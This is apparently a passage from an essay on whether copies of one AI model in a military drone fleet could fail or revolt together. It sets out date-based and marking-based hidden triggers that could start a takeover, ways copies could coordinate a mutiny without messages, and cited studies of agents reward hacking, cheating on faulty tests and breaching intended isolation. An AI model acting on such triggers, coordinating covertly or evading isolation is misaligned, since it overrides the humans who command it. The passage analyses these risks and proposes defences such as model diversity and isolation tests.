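The formula comes from the variance of the share of drones that are wrong. For independent drones, this variance is p(1 − p)/N. Correlation ρ multiplies it by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the fleet's results vary as much as those of N_eff independent drones. With 1,000 drones and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 3.3. Adding more drones hardly changes this, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces 1,000 drones to the equivalent of about 91.

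If each of the 1,000 drones is wrong 5% of the time, an average of 50 are wrong on each occasion, however correlated their errors are. If the errors are independent, the number is usually between 36 and 64, with a standard deviation of about 7. A correlation of 0.3 raises the standard deviation to about 120. One likely pattern is then that almost none are wrong on most days and several hundred are wrong on a few. An army can plan for a steady loss of 50 drones but may lose a battle if 500 fail on the same day.

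The difference is even greater for the chance that a whole group fails. Suppose each drone in a group of six, about as many as flew over Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, errs 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all six err together with probability 0.05⁶, or about once in 64 million flights. If their errors are perfectly correlated, all six err together 5% of the time. If their errors are partly correlated, the chance depends on what causes the correlation. For example, if some common condition makes all six succeed or fail together 30% of the time, and they are otherwise independent, the chance is about 1.5%, nearly a million times the independent figure.

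The effective number describes how much a fleet's results vary, not whether the copies share a purpose. The correlation changes with conditions. It might be low in clear weather, when the few errors come from odd camera angles, but close to 1 in the first heavy snow if the training images contained none.

### How copies could act together without messages

Shared errors require the least sophisticated AI. A small vision network on a cheap computer can make them, and drones in Ukraine already carry such networks. Copies of a recognition model usually give similar answers to similar images, so if the model mistakes a fire engine for a missile launcher in evening light, any copy that sees a fire engine at dusk may attack it. An enemy who captures one drone could also look for a paint pattern that fools its software and use that pattern against the rest of the fleet. But these errors depend on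 what is in front of the camera, so they are much more likely to cause simultaneous accidents than a takeover.

Copies can also respond to a shared cue, an event that all of them can detect and that triggers the same instruction in each. The cue could be a date, a false satellite signal or the loss of the link itself. Ordinary lost-link rules already work this way. If someone had hidden a different instruction in the software, jamming might start the takeover it was supposed to prevent. Even a drone that cannot plan could respond to a cue, using a clock and a few lines of code or a vision network trained to behave differently when it sees a certain marking.

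For a usurper who wants drones to revolt simultaneously, a date is a more useful cue than loss of contact. Jamming is uneven, so drones that act when they lose contact would start at different times, and those outside the jammer's range might not start at all. A date would trigger every drone with a working clock at once. However, inspectors could find a date cue more easily, by setting a test drone's clock forward.

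The most demanding possibility is that each copy works out what the others will do. Philosophers and game theorists illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But if the players are exact copies with the same information and no randomness, they must make the same choice. The only possible results are then 3 points each or 1 point each, so a player that reasons this way will cooperate. The usual objection is that one player's choice still doesn't cause the other's.

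Language models have produced both arguments. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes games in which the instructions told a model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. At a stated similarity of 60%, one response favoured cooperation because the other player would probably reach the same conclusion. Another response was to defect, on the grounds that two similar players would both see that defecting scores more points. If the partner copies the choice 60% of the time and otherwise defects, the first argument gives an expected score of 1.8 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, using the points above.

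A mutiny has a similar structure to this game. Suppose an AI that runs an isolated group of drones has aims it could achieve only if most other groups revolted too. Singh's human plotters need a broadcast to overcome each officer's hesitation, but an AI could treat its own decision as evidence of what its copies are deciding. To reason this way, it would need to understand its situation, know that copies exist and plan ahead. A large language model on a command vehicle's computer might be able to do this, but a target-recognition network can't.

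It would also have to assume that the other groups still ran the same software. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if that code is identical to its own, byte for byte. Nobody can exploit CliqueBot, but it does not cooperate with the same program in a different format. Another program, FairBot, avoids this problem by looking for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Both programs need to read the opponent's code, which a cut-off weapon cannot do, so an AI on board could only guess whether the last update had reached the others.

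### Tests of silent coordination

Language models are already good at matching one another's choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One set of instructions only asked for an answer, a second rewarded giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third rewarded giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times under each set of instructions, with no memory of earlier answers, and 301 people did the same tasks for money. The table gives the share of pairs that chose the same answer.

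| Pairs | Just answer | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

An agreement rate of 72% means that the most popular answer accounts for at least 72% of copies on average, because two randomly chosen copies can't agree more often than the share of copies that give that answer. In a fleet of 1,000, at least 720 copies would typically make the same choice without communicating. The earlier example of a share that might be enough for a takeover was 70% of a force.

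Most of this agreement needed no strategy, since copies already matched 58% of the time when nobody had asked them to. Models that were told their partner was an identical copy wrote more about their partner's identity, but this information raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points when the aim was to match and lowered it by only 2 points when the aim was to differ. These results are therefore better evidence that copies share habits than that they coordinate by reasoning about one another. The test also measured only whether copies would converge on an answer, such as the name of a city, when told to. It did not measure whether they would decide for themselves to do something their operators had forbidden.

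Greater reasoning ability may not make this kind of coordination much easier. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on cultural knowledge. Making one model reason more didn't improve its coordination. Its longer explanations often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in a list, which fails if the players receive the list in different orders. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups.

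Copies have more trouble when they need to do different things. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this the symmetry trap. In one test, two agents running the same model had to collect eight balls within ten steps without communicating. If both picked the same ball, neither got it. With randomness turned off, they never finished, because they kept picking the same ball, colliding and then changing their choice in the same way. Labelling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference by itself. Isolated drones facing six tanks could similarly all attack the same one.

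This would hinder a usurper as well as an army. Seizing a capital means sending some units to the ministries, some to the airport and some to the roads, and identical copies might all choose the same building. A simple act such as refusing to fire on the usurper's troops needs no division of labour, so cut-off copies could do it more easily. But dividing work isn't very hard. Yuan and colleagues had each agent use its label and the layout of the scene to work out how to divide the whole task, then do its own part. Across table-top, household and aerial survey scenarios, the success rate was 99.6%, compared with 71.1% when agents tried to predict one another. Military drones usually have serial numbers that could serve as labels, and an army has good reason to teach its drones to divide targets this way.

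### Copies behave differently when they have contact

The best evidence against treating copies as one agent comes from an experiment in which contact between agents made a large difference. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 AI agents and gave them programming problems. One of the tests for each solution was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Agents were not allowed to write code just to pass the test, but they could stop and report the fault. Over five rounds, each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest.

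Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. All of them ran the same model with the same instructions, so if the model alone had determined their behaviour, the two groups would have cheated at similar rates. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, as cheating passed from neighbour to neighbour. If bad behaviour spread among weapons in a similar way, jamming would stop it from passing from one cut-off group to the next.

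The spread also had limits. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In other experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, even after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. Because Vaid planted the first cheat, the network results show how misconduct spreads but not how often it would start in a deployed fleet.

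Another of the experiments supports the idea of a shared cue. Agents with no teammates received one extra sentence stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of those agents, 30 out of 68 (44%) cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 (6%) that had an empty team record and no such sentence. The extra sentence therefore increased cheating without any contact between agents. A careless order or update sent to a whole fleet before a blackout might do the same, and the islands would then misbehave together without communicating.

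Contact between agents can correct bad behaviour as well as spread it. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. Jamming would block both the bad example and the warning. Its effect would depend on whether the trouble began in one cut-off group, where isolation would contain it, or came from an instruction that every group already had.

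People can also be wrong about whether copies are isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, found that roughly 1,200 agents "meant to be isolated from one another" had communicated. Shared services make this easier, because copies tend to look in the same places. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model a quiz and a shared space for notes, forbade them to exchange answers, and didn't tell them where in that space to look. The copies still often found one another's notes, more often in larger groups. Averaged over five models, they picked up forbidden answers in 17% of opportunities with two copies and in 56% with 128.

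An army that relies on isolation would therefore have to test it by checking more than the radios, because drones with no radio contact may still share a maintenance computer, map store or courier drone. Inspectors could put a harmless marker into one isolated group's system and see whether it turned up in another's.

### What makes copies differ

Copies of a model in the field rarely receive the same input. One drone films a truck from the side in sunlight, while another films it from above through a dirty lens. These differences make the copies' errors less correlated in borderline cases, where a small change in the image changes the answer. They help much less when the model has a general weakness, such as a lack of snow in its training images, and not at all against a trigger that depends on the date.

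Copies that reason identically can also fail to coordinate because they have different information. For example, two isolated groups might be guarding a bridge and a ford, with either able to attack the enemy's base instead. They can defeat the enemy's main force only by meeting it together. The group at the bridge sees nobody, concludes that the enemy has stayed at home and leaves for the base. The group at the ford sees the main force coming and stays to fight it alone. Both copies follow the same rule sensibly, but they lose the battle. Because they share a model, each can predict what the other would do with the same information, but neither knows what the other has seen.

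Some machines in a jammed force will also be running older versions of the model because they missed the latest update. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes differences in cooperation between providers and between generations of models, so an AI that expected its copies to cooperate could be wrong about an older version. But new versions aren't necessarily very different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared two of Meta's Llama models, one of them a vision model apparently based on an earlier text model. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

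Local training could separate copies further. An island that retrains its model on forest images will gradually diverge from one that uses city images. This takes time and a suitable computer, and headquarters no longer knows exactly what each island is running. Designers could also add randomness. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies agreed less when the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, was higher. But a weapon that may respond differently to the same picture is hard to certify, and most armies would probably prefer one that responds the same way each time.

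Uniformity also has a safety advantage, because engineers can study one copy and learn about all of them, which an army can't do with soldiers. Engineers can run the copy through a million simulated attacks, set its clock ten years ahead and cut its link in every way they can think of. If they find a fault, the same correction will work for the whole fleet. Each difference between copies makes a shared failure less likely but gives testers more to check. Planned and tested variety is therefore better than accidental variety, such as that caused by missed updates.

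### Fielding several different models

Militaries could create that variety deliberately by buying several models, which Forethought recommends as a safeguard against coups. If units chose for themselves, they would probably all pick the most accurate one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse why this can be a collective mistake. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluators or a shared, more accurate ranking algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, even though its own evaluators might have caught an error in the ranking. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, there are cases in which each firm does better to use the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two would hire better people overall if neither used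 it.

Two isolated missile batteries that take their targets from copies of one ranking system could make the same mistake. The average loss may be small, though. In a numerical example from Ballestero and colleagues, 73% of the people hired are highly productive if two firms' AI systems examine different evidence, and 69% if they examine the same evidence. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare is not grave. These results concern average quality in a market, and an average hides the rare day when everything fails at once, which is the greater danger for a force.

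Using several models helps less the more their errors overlap. Suppose again that a fleet has 1,000 drones and that the errors of any two drones running the same model have a correlation of 0.3. The table compares a fleet running one model with a fleet split equally among four.

| Models in the fleet | Correlation between drones with different models | Effective number of independent systems |
|---|---|---|
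| 1 | – | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4.4 |

With a correlation of 0.2 between models, even ten models would raise the effective number only to 4.7.

Real language models share many of their errors. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random guessing would have produced 13% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even if they came from different companies, so an army that chose models for accuracy would tend to get less variety. One model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. These percentages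 can't be used as values of ρ, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong. The 0.3 in the fleet example is an assumption, and an army would have to measure the real correlation on its own targets.

Taking a vote among models doesn't always help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't show which one.

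Mixing models does more to prevent silent coordination, though how much depends on the task. In the quiz that Tan and colleagues ran, two copies of one model chose the same place for their notes 30% of the time, and two copies of another did so 64% of the time. When one copy of each was paired, they chose the same place only about 5% of the time, so groups that mixed the two models exchanged fewer answers than the average of the unmixed groups. In the experiment with cities and colours, however, different models that were trying to match succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 31% for people.

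A weapon could also carry a second model and attack only if both models identified the target. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to about 1.7%, a third of the error rate with one model. However, the weapon would not attack some real targets because the models disagreed. The extra hardware needn't cost much. At $70 each, the price of The Fourth Law's module, adding a second module to 100,000 drones would cost $7 million.

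Development costs more than the modules. Each model needs its own training, testing, updates and specialists, and the second-best model may be noticeably worse. Suppose the best model errs 5% of the time and the second-best 8%. A fleet split equally between them averages 65 errors per thousand decisions instead of 50, but it is less likely to fail completely. If each model has a 2% chance of a disabling fault during a campaign, a fleet with one model has a 2% chance of losing everything. With two models and independent faults, that chance falls to 0.04%, although the chance of losing exactly half the fleet rises to about 3.9%. The extra errors may be acceptable if the weapons are cheap drones, but less so if each one is a scarce missile.

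The benefit disappears if the two models share a component. Two suppliers might start from the same open model, train on the same military images, or send their updates through an office that one usurper controls. Buying from separate companies is therefore not enough, and the army would also need to trace what each product is made from.

It would also have to decide how to distribute the models. If a usurper needs 70% of the force, no single model should run on that much of it. An equal split between two suppliers would meet this condition. Giving each island only one model would be simpler to maintain, but a fault could then disable or turn every drone in some islands. If each island has both models, its soldiers will still have some working drones, and they may notice the fault sooner because half their drones behave differently from the rest.
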